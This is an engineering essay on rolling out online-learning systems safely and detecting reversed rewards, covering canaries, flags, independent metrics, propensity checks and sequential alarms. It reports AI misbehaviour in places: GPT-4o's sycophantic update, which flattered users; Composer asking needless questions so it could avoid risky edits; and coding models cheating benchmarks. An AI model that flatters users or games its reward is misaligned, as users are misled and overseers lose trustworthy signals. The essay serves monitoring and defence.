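At each step, software should be able to reverse the change without waiting for a person. *Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) describes how Cloudflare does this when it releases new code. Each team chooses measures of its service's health, such as the share of requests that returned an error over the last ten minutes, and sets a limit, such as 0.1%. If the measure deteriorates where the new code is running, the system restores the old version. Cloudflare also tests the rules on data from past incidents to see how quickly they would have triggered a rollback.

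An error rate would not detect a reversed objective, so a learner's release needs the measurements covered in the next section. After reverting the settings, operators have to restore the policy separately.

A learner's routine policy updates are too frequent to all follow this procedure. At MSN's pace of one update every five minutes, an hour-long canary for each would leave a dozen running at once. It is more practical to reserve the full procedure for changes to the settings and to give each new policy a quick automatic test against a known safe policy. As in a replay, the quick test must use raw outcomes, not just the live reward.

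### When a canary's faults reach everyone

In ordinary software, a canary release confines most faults to the users who receive it, but in an online-learning system it does so only if the system doesn't use the canary's records to train the policy that everyone else gets.

Suppose a canary release applies new settings to 1% of traffic, and a units error makes the rewards for that traffic 50 times too large. Inverse propensity scoring weights each record in proportion to its reward, so the canary contributes 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 to the total training weight and the remaining traffic contributes 0.99. The canary's share is 0.5/1.49, or about a third.

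If the canary's users are a random sample, the order of the topics stays the same on average, but the scores become much noisier. When clicks are rare, the learner needs about (0.99 + 0.01 × 50²)/1.49² ≈ 12 times as many records to reach the same accuracy.

The effect is worse if the canary's users differ from the rest. Suppose the canary covers a city whose football team has just won a final, where 10% of visitors click on sports and 2% on politics. Elsewhere, 4% click on sports and 5% on politics. If the learner does not use location, its scores become:

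sports = 0.99 × 4% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 9.0%

politics = 0.99 × 5% + 0.5 × 2% ≈ 6.0%

The whole country now gets sports. With correct rewards, politics would have led by 5.0% to 4.1%.

Suppose that the canary's users are again a random sample, but the error also reverses the sign of their rewards. At 1% of traffic, the net weight is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, and the learner still favors the right topics. At 2%, the net weight is 0.98 − 1.00 = −0.02, so the policy reverses for all users, including the 98% with the correct settings. A cap on the size of the rewards that the learner accepts would stop this error, but it would not stop reversed rewards of normal size.

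Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found this kind of leakage in a live recommender with millions of users. In some countries, the test version promoted recently published content. Users also engaged more with that content in countries that kept the old version but had similar tastes to the test countries. The effect probably spread through the shared training data. Nothing was wrong with the new version, but a faulty reward could spread the same way.

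Engineers can isolate a canary in three ways.

| Arrangement | How it works | What a reversed reward does in the canary | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learners | The canary and the other users each have a learner that trains only on their own records | Makes the canary's policy visibly worse | The canary learns slowly from little data |
| Frozen learning | The canary serves a fixed policy, and no learner trains on its records | Changes the log but not the page | The fixed policy goes out of date |
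| Excluded logs | The canary serves the shared policy, which keeps learning from everyone else | Changes the log but not the page | The shared learner loses the canary's share of the data |

All three protect the other users. Freezing learning or excluding logs is good enough for a change to the serving code or the page layout. Either can hide a fault in a change to the reward, because a canary that never learns from the new reward will look healthy even if the reward has the wrong sign. A frozen canary also needs a frozen comparison group. Otherwise the canary's policy becomes outdated while the comparison group keeps learning, which makes a harmless change look bad.

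Of the three options, only separate learners test what the policy learns from the new reward, but they need a lot of traffic. On MSN data, Agarwal and colleagues' learner overtook the editors' ordering after about 65,000 interactions, or roughly a minute at 1,000 requests a second. A learner with 1% of that traffic would need almost two hours. At Complex, which had about 35,000 events a day, a learner with 1% of the traffic would need about six months. Starting the canary from a copy of the live policy avoids the poor early period, but the effects of a bad reward then take longer to appear because of the earlier training.

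Small canaries can also make the comparison unfair. Brennan and colleagues warn that a model performs worse simply because it has less training data, so a good change could fail. One remedy is to compare the canary with a group of equal size that keeps the old settings, train a separate learner on each group, and leave all other users out of the analysis. A 1% canary would then be compared with another 1% of users.

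If the logs contain raw events, a fourth arrangement avoids most of the data shortage. The canary's learner recalculates the reward for everyone's records under the new settings and trains on all of them, while the main learner does not train on the canary's records. The canary then learns at nearly full speed, and a fault reaches only 1% of users. The canary's learner is in effect a shadow learner that serves a few users. This arrangement looks like the best choice for most changes to a reward.

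Other methods share only some of the records. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) describes one tested at Dable, a South Korean advertising company whose models choose an ad and bid for the space to show it. The test model trains on a record from the old model only if it would have ranked the same ad highly and would not have bid much less. In live tests, this kept business results closer to those of a model without interference than either full sharing or full separation did. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) instead weights each record by how likely each version was to produce it. Both methods make comparisons fairer but do little for safety, because they select or weight records by the choice made, not the reward, so a record with the right ad and a reward 50 times too large would pass.

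### A canary that looks better than it is

Shared data can also make a harmful change look good. Suppose the mistyped exploration rate from the earlier example, 0.33% instead of 33%, goes to a canary that shares its training data with everyone. The four topics have click rates of 5%, 4%, 3% and 2%. The other users still get a random topic on 33% of views, so their click rate is 0.67 × 5% + 0.33 × 3.5% ≈ 4.5%. The canary's users nearly always get the best topic and click 5% of the time. Their click rate is about 11% higher, so an automatic check would approve the change. But once everyone has the new setting, the system will make hardly any random choices and have little data for detecting changes in readers' interests.

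*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves a general version of this result. It covers simple learners that choose among fixed options, and measures their regret, the reward a learner loses by not always choosing the best option. A learner that never explores can settle on a poor option, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. When it shares data with a learner that does explore, its regret stays below a constant while the other learner's keeps growing. An experiment that compares the two while they share data would therefore pick the wrong winner. If both learners explore enough and one explores too much, sharing data does not change the winner.

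Their remedy is to watch the average result over all users at each step of the release. If it falls as the version that seems better receives more traffic, the team should suspect that the comparison is wrong. This check takes almost no extra work, but the warning may come late. In the news site example, the overall click rate would rise at first as more users avoided random topics. It would fall only when too few random choices remained to keep the policy current, which might not happen until the last step or later. The average also moves with the day's events. The review of settings is a more reliable defence, since a reviewer would see the exploration rate fall a hundredfold.

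### The life of a flag

A flag that controls the reward should follow the same release procedure, but it also needs a plan for its removal. When engineers create it, they should record:

- a name that no earlier flag has used
- an owner, preferably a team, since individuals change jobs
- the behaviour for each value, and the value that applies if the setting is missing
- an expiry date, and the condition for removing the flag before then.

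When a flag reaches its expiry date, the system should send the owner a reminder and block further changes to the flag until someone responds. Expiry should not switch anything, because that could change the objective without anyone noticing, as an expiring experiment can.

Once the new behaviour has reached all users and the team has decided to keep it, the flag is no longer needed and is best removed in a fixed order. The engineers first make the new behaviour the default, then release code that contains neither the flag check nor the old behaviour. They delete the setting only after confirming that every server is running that code, because servers with older code would otherwise fall back on whatever default they had. Each of these steps changes a live system and needs its own canary.

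Engineers should never reuse a retired flag's name. Knight's loss is one reason. Another is that engineers may replay an online learner's logs or retrain from them months later. If "new reward = yes" meant one thing in March and another in September, a learner trained on both months would mix two objectives.

Kill switches should not have an expiry date, because they have to remain available. They need a date for the next test instead, and the test should cover every type of rule or model that the switch can disable. Cloudflare's staff followed a well-established procedure in December 2025, but nobody had tried it on the type of rule they were disabling. Staging slows down an emergency switch, so a reasonable compromise is to allow instant use during an incident and require a staged release for routine work, such as turning off an internal tool.

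### How often to release a new policy

Experienced teams disagree about how often a learner should release a new policy.

After its 2019 research project, OpenAI came to favour collecting labels in large batches and training on each batch before collecting the next. During the project's live runs, labels had to come back quickly, which left little time to check them, and the team often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished. Batches also simplify recovery, because human labels are expensive and the data set therefore stays small enough to retrain from the original model every time. OpenAI still wanted new labels as the model changed, because labels collected only on the original model's output had given poor results in the summarisation task.

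Cursor updates Composer as often as every five hours, and Jackson and colleagues argue that this speed makes training safer. Data produced by the same model that is being trained reflect its current behaviour, while older data increase the risk of over-optimisation, which means pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose Composer asks users too few questions, and records from that version show that more questions lead to better results. After a few updates, it asks about the right number. Further training on the old records would still push it to ask more, whereas fresh records would show that the extra questions annoy people.

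This argument assumes that the reward starts to penalize a behaviour once the system overdoes it. When Composer began to ask too many questions, a quirk in the reward kept the incentive from reversing, so fresh data could not correct the behaviour. If the objective were fully inverted, fresh data would only help the learner find the worst behaviour sooner.

For such cases, Cursor relies on its pre-release tests, which include its own benchmark, CursorBench. A new model goes live only if it shows no significant regression. These tests do not depend on the live reward, so a sudden reversal would probably fail them, though a slow decline might pass. Cursor does not publish its limits, but suppose it accepts any model that scores no more than 1% below the previous one. With a release every five hours, a model that lost 1% each time would be almost 30% worse after a week without ever failing.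 Comparing each release with a fixed older model as well would catch this decline.

In a live comparison, users kept 2.28% more of Composer 1.5's edits with this training and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The comparison supports learning from users but does not show that five hours is a better interval than a day. The interval may also have to change. Users now respond to most edits within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and users to return only every few hours.

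Daily batches would have lost MSN many clicks, since the frozen policy in the Microsoft study got about a quarter fewer clicks than a fresh one on the second day and less than half as many on the third. Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between the tasks. News goes out of date quickly, but OpenAI's labellers were judging whether sentences were cheerful, and people's idea of that hardly changes from week to week.

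However, the MSN figures do not show that a policy has to change every five minutes. If the decline were steady, a policy would lose very roughly 1% to 3% of its clicks for each hour of age, although breaking news would make the loss uneven. Hourly releases would then keep most of the benefit of five-minute releases and give the team twelve times as long to check each batch of records. A sensible interval is the longest one whose loss of clicks the service can accept. If that is too short for the checks the team considers essential, the team has to make them faster or accept that some policies will reach users before anyone has checked the data behind them.

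## Choosing measurements that reveal a reversed objective

The learner's own reward is the wrong measure of a live policy, because an inverted learner's reward rises as it gets better at pursuing the wrong objective. In the earlier example of a coding assistant that earns 1 for an accepted suggestion and −1 for a rejected one, a reversed sign leaves the average at 0 on the first day. The learner then moves towards suggestions that users dislike, and by the time acceptance has dropped to 30%, the team's main chart shows the average reward rising steadily to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

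Jackson and colleagues note that a coding model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and there is nothing outside the benchmark to check that score against. A live service has real users, but their reactions help only if the team measures them separately from the reward. The team must therefore collect at least one measurement through a system that shares no code or settings with the reward.

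### What counts as a separate path

On the news site, a click passes through the joining service, the filters and the reward code before it reaches the learner. A dashboard that reads the data after these steps will repeat any error they introduce. The web server that delivers the articles is a better source, since it can count every article it sends. If the reward code swaps clicks and non-clicks, the server's count falls while the reward rises.

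Settings that a measurement shares with the learner are easy to overlook. Suppose a monitoring page calculates "reader satisfaction" with the same report weight that the learner uses. If that weight flips from −50 to 50, satisfaction appears to rise with every report. Unweighted measurements, such as reports per thousand views, don't have this problem.

A shared filter can even reverse a result by itself. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that increased the number of slides at the top of MSN's home page from 12 to 16. Measured engagement fell significantly because the extra slides made some readers so active that the filter for automated traffic removed them as bots. After engineers adjusted the filter, the experiment showed a big increase. A reward and a dashboard that both used the filtered data would have shown the same false drop.

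A measurement can also change because more or fewer records arrive from users' devices. When Skype tested a new way of delivering notifications to iPhones, several call statistics changed unexpectedly. The app stored its records on the phone and sent them in batches over wifi, losing the oldest if it waited too long. The new notifications kept the app awake a few seconds longer, so more records got through. Statistics from Skype's servers remained valid. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend comparing the number of events that devices report with the servers' own count of the same events. Where the server has no count, the device can number its events so that gaps in the sequence show losses.

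### The Bing bug

A measurement collected through a separate path can still go up when the service gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. During an ordinary experiment that did not involve an online learner, a bug gave the users in the experiment very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user rose by over 30%.

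When a bug made Bing's search results worse, people who couldn't find an answer searched again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements now looked relatively useful. The counts of searches and clicks were accurate. Bing's executives judged its progress mainly by its share of all searches and its revenue, and the bug improved both. An online learner rewarded for either could have learned to produce poor results without any bug.

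To find a better measure, the Bing team split the number of queries into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users is not a useful measure in an experiment, because the design fixes how many users each group has. Queries per session is ambiguous, because fewer queries can mean that people found their answers quickly or that they gave up. The team therefore chose sessions per user as the key metric to increase, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

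Poor results can raise queries per session on the first day, but users take longer to drift away, so a short experiment captures mostly the gain. If queries per session rise by 10%, a 9% drop in sessions per user is enough to cancel the gain in queries per user, since 1.10 × 0.91 ≈ 1.

The MSN team made a similar check when it introduced its learner, which was rewarded for clicks. Agarwal and colleagues report that sessions per user and average session length held steady or improved while clicks rose. This is good evidence that clicks were a reasonable target on that page. But session measures react slowly, and Dmitriev and colleagues warn that running an experiment longer doesn't reduce the uncertainty in many counts of this type. The section on alarms covers how much data a team needs.

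### GPT-4o and the users who came back

Measuring return visits failed as a safeguard at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users' reactions fed into GPT-4o's training, as they do in an online learner, although GPT-4o was not one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had released five major updates since May 2024, each of which combined many separately tested changes to the training.

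The reward for GPT-4o combined several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the older signals have weight 1 − w, the frank answer's combined score is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds about 0.43. Below that point, raising w narrows the gap without changing the order, so several small increases can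 each look harmless but together reverse the preference.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. In A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small share of users, those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

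Better engagement data would probably not have changed the result. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test had preferred the update and were more likely to return to it daily. Bing's sessions per user falls when poor search results drive people to a competitor, but flattery brings at least some users back, so a similar measure would have favoured the update.

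OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's written instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was one of the last couple of updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. Comparing each model with the one before it can miss a fault that grows over several releases.

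In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Whether that remedy works depends on how the company measures satisfaction, because daily return visits had also been misleading. Some users also stayed attached to the model. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day.

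This case shows that several measurements can fail together if they all depend on what users like in the moment. Only the expert testers, who judged the answers directly, noticed a problem before release. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such concerns even when A/B tests look good. Because the reward was badly balanced rather than inverted, the case doesn't show how fast these measurements would detect a full reversal.

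### A set of measurements

No single measurement would have worked in all of these cases, so a team needs several with different weaknesses.

| Measurement | Source on the news site | Effect of a reversed click reward | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw outcomes | Web server's count of articles opened | Falls | Outcomes that nobody records |
| Guardrail metrics | Reports, cancellations, return visits | Usually worsen, some of them slowly | Harm that users enjoy |
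| Permanent comparison group | Random visitors who get a fixed rule | The learner does worse than the rule | Faults that affect both groups |
| Action frequencies | Log of topics shown | Shift towards unpopular topics | Whether a shift is good or bad |
| Agreement with human judgement | Editors who rate a random sample of decisions | Drops well below half | Rare failures and the raters' own mistakes |
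| Complaints | Readers' letters and messages | Rise | Users who leave quietly or like the fault |

Raw outcomes should include the numerator and denominator of every ratio. When MSN moved a group of links higher up its page, the group's click rate fell by 40% because views of the links rose by 200% while clicks rose by 74%. A learner constantly changes what people see, so its ratios shift for the same reason. If a reversed learner halves the number of clicks, reports per click will double even if reports per view stay the same.

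A guardrail metric is a measurement that must not worsen much, whatever happens to the main target. Dmitriev and colleagues give page loading time as the usual example on a website. Loading time would not reveal a reversed objective, since a page of unpopular stories loads as fast as a page of popular ones. A learner needs guardrails that reflect harm to users, including some that count what people see as well as what they do. Facebook's engineers, for instance, noticed their failed demotions because misinformation surged in the feed.

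The permanent comparison group is a random share of users, perhaps 1%, whose content is always chosen by a fixed rule. Suppose four topics have click rates of 5%, 4%, 3% and 2%, and the editors' fixed choice gets 4%. A healthy learner that explores on 33% of views averages about 4.5%, which is 13% more than the editors' choice. With a reversed reward, it averages about 2.5%, or 38% less. On a slow news day, when every click rate halves, the healthy learner gets only about 2.3%. An alarm based on click rate alone could falsely signal a reversal, even though the learner would still be 13% ahead of the comparison group.

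The rule should be one that stays useful without training. A frozen copy of an old policy is a poor choice for news, because its performance can drop by half within two days. Operators should also check the size of the group. If 1% of visitors should be in it and the logs show 0.9%, something is probably removing people from one side of the comparison, which may make it invalid. Microsoft's experiments routinely include this check, and a mismatch usually means the results are unusable.

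The comparison has to cover everyone in each group. In a Bing experiment on a new ranking algorithm, sessions per user rose both among people who saw a certain kind of link and among people who did not, but did not change significantly overall, because the algorithm had changed who saw the link. Suppose 100 people who see the link average 10 sessions and 100 who don't average 4. If 20 people with 7 sessions each stop seeing the link, the averages rise to 10.75 and 4.5, although nobody's number of sessions has changed. An online learner decides who sees what, so it can easily produce the same misleading result in any group that a team defines by what the learner showed.

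### Action frequencies and Composer's edits

Counting how often the learner takes each action is the fastest of the six measurements because it requires no reward and no join window. If the click log were reversed, the news site's least popular topic would rise from about 8% of views to about 75%, starting with the first policy trained on the bad records.

Cursor's team used such a count to discover that Composer was asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, so the team wanted Composer to ask some, but Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates would have fallen steeply without intervention.

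Measuring the quality of the edits might not have revealed the problem. If a model edits only when it is confident, users will keep a larger share of its edits, even as they get less done. The edit rate revealed the problem because it included requests that ended without an edit. But a falling rate could also have meant that Composer had become appropriately cautious, so someone had to read the conversations to find out which had happened.

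Slow changes are harder to see because consecutive models may look almost the same. The chart therefore needs a fixed reference, such as the average for a month when people confirmed that the system was working well.

### Human ratings and complaints

For the fifth measurement, people rate a random sample of live decisions without seeing the reward. The team then counts how often the ratings and the reward rank pairs of these decisions in the same order. If the rankings normally match for 80% of pairs, a reversed reward would lower this to 20%, and an uninformative reward would give about 50%. Unlike the ordering test before release, which uses a fixed file, this sample can include situations that nobody anticipated.

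The sample must come from the records before any filtering. A filtered sample would have hidden Composer's invalid tool commands from the raters, for example. The raters also need a written standard that doesn't come from the reward. If OpenAI had asked raters only which answer they liked, they might well have picked the flattering one, as its users did. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, so a rater applying them could have marked that answer down.

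Teams should repeat the ratings for as long as the learner runs, because a good reward can become a bad one. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner in a clinical trial for people with high blood pressure. The learner decided whether to send a reminder when a participant arrived at a shop or restaurant, and its reward was whether the person opened the trial's app within 30 minutes. The researchers wanted people to choose food with less salt. They expected opening the app to be a good sign at first, but a participant who had formed the habit of choosing such food might no longer need the app, and the reward would then record that success as a failure.

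A small random sample will usually miss rare failures. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, 200 ratings a day will include one about every 50 days. Companies with a lot of traffic can use automatic graders to check far more answers. OpenAI now estimates before release how often a model would break its content rules in production. It cautions that traffic changes over time and that tests can't fully recreate real use. Still, it says its earlier estimates could predict whether the true rate would rise very significantly. A completely reversed objective would presumably cause an increase that large.

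Complaints reach a company through its support desk or in public, outside the learner's data path. ChatGPT's most vocal users objected to the April update right away. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. An earlier warning came in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling e-mails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Because these e-mails weren't complaints, a system that counted only angry messages would have missed them, so someone has to read at least a sample of everything that arrives.

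### Estimating what another policy would have earned

A comparison group tests one rule, and some users have to live with the result. Inverse propensity scoring can estimate the result of any rule from the live log. Suppose a learner with two possible actions makes 10,000 decisions:

| Action | Times shown | Propensity | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.1 | 60 | 6% |
| B | 9,000 | 0.9 | 180 | 2% |

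The live system earned 240 clicks, or 2.4%. To estimate the result of always showing A, we count each click on A as 1/0.1 = 10 clicks. The 60 clicks become 600, and 600/10,000 = 6.0%. By the same method, always showing B would have earned (180/0.9)/10,000 = 2.0%. The learner is giving 90% of its traffic to the worse action. It may not have caught up with a change in taste, but if the gap persists through several updates, engineers should suspect an error in the reward.

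Besides automatic rollback, Agarwal and colleagues suggest using these estimates to raise an alert when the learner performs worse than a reasonable baseline. Several of their customers planned to install such alerts but had not done so when the paper appeared.

The estimates are uncertain. Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, use the usual 95% interval:

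estimate ± 1.96 × σ/√N

Here N is the number of records and σ is the standard deviation of the amounts they contribute. For A, 60 records contribute 10 each and the rest contribute 0, so σ is about 0.77 and the interval is 6.0% ± 1.5 points. For B, the interval is 2.0% ± 0.3 points. The estimate for A is less precise because the learner seldom shows A. This is a problem for a safeguard because, as an inverted learner moves away from the good action, it collects less evidence about the policy that should replace it, down to a minimum set by the exploration rate.

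A team can raise that minimum propensity for the actions that matter most to the estimate. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which 1,000 records from a well-chosen logging policy were as informative as 100,000 from uniform random choice. Li and colleagues advise exploring close to an existing policy when evaluating small changes to it. A learner could therefore show the safe policy's choice more often than other exploratory actions. Doubling that choice's minimum propensity would roughly halve the variance of the estimate.

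### Checking the weights

The estimate of 6.0% is correct only if A had a 10% chance of appearing each time. The log can be used to check this. Each record that matches the policy under test gets a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability that the policy's action appears, and every other record gets a weight of 0. A record's expected weight is then p × 1/p = 1, so the average over the whole log should be close to 1. In the example, it is (1,000 × 10)/10,000 = 1.

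Now suppose editors replace B with A on 500 pages, and the system logs them as A with a propensity of 0.1. Of the 10,000 records, 1,500 are now for A, so the average weight is (1,500 × 10)/10,000 = 1.5. Chance can't explain this, because the number of A records should be about 1,000 with a standard deviation of 30. If readers click on the extra A pages at the usual 6%, the estimate for always showing A rises from 6.0% to 9.0%.

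Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, used this check on over 103 million ad displays from the advertising company Criteo. They also calculated a self-normalised estimate, which is the original estimate divided by the average weight. In the example, this gives 9.0%/1.5 = 6.0%, which is correct if the overridden pages were a random selection. A dashboard should show the average weight alongside the corrected figure, because the corrected figure alone would hide the logging fault.

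The check becomes unreliable when propensities are very small. Criteo's banners held one to six products, and the number of possible combinations grew quickly with each added product. When Lefortier and colleagues tested a policy of uniform random choice, the average weight was 0.982 for one product and 0.931 for two. With three or more, the average could fall so far below 1 that the confidence interval excluded 1. Most of the expected weight came from a few extremely rare displays that even a large sample tended to miss. An average somewhat below 1 may therefore be a sampling problem rather than a bug. The mistyped exploration rate of 0.33% would cause the same problem.

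Li and colleagues found that verifying propensities was one of the most critical steps in their work on a commercial search engine, and sometimes difficult. Small errors matter most when the propensity is near zero. If the true propensity is 0.01 and the log records 0.005, the record gets twice the weight it should. One of their tests gives each decision a value of 1/p when A appears and 1/(1 − p) when it does not, where p is the logged chance of showing A. These values should average 2. With the 500 overrides, the average is (1,500 × 10 + 8,500/0.9)/10,000 ≈ 2.44.

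They warn that such tests catch only some faults. For example, if editors replace B with A 500 times in the morning and A with B 500 times in the evening, the average weight for the day is still 1. Calculating the average separately for each hour and each page would reveal the problem.

The team in the blood-pressure trial used a related check, which Gonzalez and colleagues call statistical monitoring, for a learner whose propensities varied from one decision to the next. The team sorted decisions into bins 0.05 wide by the intended probability of sending a reminder, then compared each bin's midpoint with the share of its decisions that led to a reminder. If the code had confused "send" with "don't send", decisions with an intended probability of 0.8 would have led to reminders only 20% of the time. Three bins differed significantly from the expected value, which the team considered acceptable.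 With at most 20 bins, chance alone would account for about one such difference. The intended probabilities in a bin may also not average to its midpoint.

The trial's second system, failure monitoring, checked that each participant's policy updated on schedule, two and four months after enrolment. It also compared the results from the cloud with a copy calculated locally. The monitoring exposed a data collection fault caused by software updates, and the team fixed it within days. Gonzalez and colleagues believe that without such monitoring, researchers would discover this type of failure only after a trial had ended. Analysts reviewed the reports by hand, which was possible because the learner updated so rarely. A system like MSN's would have to automate this review.

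None of these checks would detect a reversed reward, because the weights depend only on which actions the learner took. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind their method assumes correct data. In the two-action example, suppose the log swaps clicks and non-clicks. The average weight for A is still exactly 1. But A now has 940 recorded successes and B has 8,820, so the estimates become 94.0% for always showing A, 98.0% for always showing B and 97.6% for the live system. An automatic rule based on these figures would keep the inverted learner running and reject the policy that should replace it.

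The solution is to use an outcome from the separate path. If the web server's log of delivered articles includes the identifier of each decision, the team can match the two logs without using the learner's joining service or reward code. The estimates then return to 6.0% for A and 2.4% for the live system, which makes the reversal visible. A chatbot whose only outcome is its users' approval has no such log, so its team would have to use the human ratings instead.

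## Setting alarms: detection time, false alarms and accumulated harm

Even a measurement that clearly reveals a reversed objective can raise the alarm too late. The delay between the moment a faulty policy starts serving users and the moment it stops has three parts:

detection time = wait for results + time to gather enough data + time to respond

The acceptable detection delay depends on how fast the learner changes. MSN's learner released 12 new policies in one hour, while Cursor's Composer gets at most one new version every five hours.

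### How much data an alarm needs

Suppose a team compares the click rate of a canary with that of an equally large group on the old settings. A common rule gives the number of decisions needed in each group:

n = 16 × p(1 − p)/d²

The difference between two click rates, each measured on n observations, has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the normal click rate. For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm to have an 80% chance of catching a real drop of size d, d must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d², or about 16p(1 − p)/d².

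The table applies the rule to a 1% canary on a site that makes 1,000 decisions a second, with MSN's ten-minute join window and a new policy every five minutes. Times are measured from when the first faulty policy goes live.

| Click rate falls from 4% to | Decisions per group | Time to gather them | Time including the join window | Further policies released by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 38,400 | 64 minutes | 74 minutes | 14 |
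| 2% | 1,536 | 2.6 minutes | 12.6 minutes | 2 |

Detecting a drop five times as large takes 1/25 as much data, so a full reversal is much easier to catch than a mild fault. For a large drop, most of the delay comes from the join window, so more traffic would hardly shorten it. If a person then takes 15 minutes to respond, the learner releases three more policies in that time.

Smaller sites take longer to detect the same drop. At Complex's 35,000 events a day and the same click rates, a 1% canary would need over four days to detect the large drop and 110 days to detect the small one. Splitting all the traffic equally between two groups would cut these times to about two hours and two days, but half the users would get the faulty policy. With Cursor's much higher traffic, a 1% canary of its autocomplete model would gather 38,400 requests in about 14 minutes. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to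 roll out a version of that model and collect the data for the next training step, so an automatic alarm could fire before the next version exists.

An 80% chance of detection means that one real drop in five goes unnoticed at that sample size. Raising the chance to 99% takes 2.3 times as much data. An alarm may therefore fail to go off just because the group is too small. In an MSN experiment that Dmitriev and colleagues describe, page views per user rose by 0.5%, enough to matter to the business, but the experiment could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more.

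Reducing the noise also saves time. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) analyses a canary test at a video-streaming company, where adjusting for known differences between devices clearly shortened the test. If such differences explain 30% of the variance in a measurement, the test needs about 30% less data. The reduction is usually smaller for single clicks, which are hard to predict.

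### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to one check at a sample size chosen in advance. An alarm that tests a fresh batch of data every five minutes runs 288 times a day, and if the checks are independent, it will produce about 14 false alarms a day on a healthy system. If each check covers all the data so far, the checks overlap and the false alarms come in clusters, but the chance of at least one keeps rising as the test runs.

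*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated surveys that had no real effect. The simulation ran a conventional test after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, and the share of surveys with a false positive rose far above 5%. With tests designed for continuous checking, that share stayed below 5%.

At Microsoft, Dmitriev and colleagues found that stopping an experiment early and extending it past its planned end were both very common mistakes. They also acknowledge that teams have to watch running experiments to shut down harmful ones quickly.

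A crude remedy is to divide the 5% among the day's 288 checks. Each check then needs a difference of about 3.8 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the required sample is 2.7 times as large. This correction is stricter than necessary when the checks overlap, because it treats each one as a separate chance of a false alarm.

### A test that allows continuous checking

*Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) proposes significance measures for A/B tests that stay valid however often people check the results. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that the canary is faulty.

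If the canary and comparison groups are the same size and the canary is healthy, each click is equally likely to come from either group. If the canary's click rate has fallen from 4% to 2%, only a third of the clicks come from the canary. A gambler betting that the rate has fallen starts with a stake of 1, which is multiplied by 4/3 after each click from the comparison group and by 2/3 after each click from the canary. With a healthy canary the bet is fair, because the average of 4/3 and 2/3 is 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake in a fair bet ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm that sounds when the stake reaches 1,000 therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever sounding falsely, even if the software checks the stake after every click.

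If the canary really has lost half its clicks, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

(1/3) × log(2/3) + (2/3) × log(4/3) ≈ 0.057 per click

Since log(1,000) is 6.9, the alarm sounds after about 122 clicks, or 3.4 minutes at the traffic in the table. That is only slightly longer than the fixed test took, and the risk of a false alarm is much lower.

The right bet size depends on the size of the fault. If the canary's rate falls only to 3.6%, this gambler loses money on average and the alarm will probably never sound. A smaller bet, which multiplies the stake by 1.053 or 0.947, would detect this drop in about 1.8 hours. The team can put half the stake on each bet and monitor the total, which delays either alarm by only about 10%.

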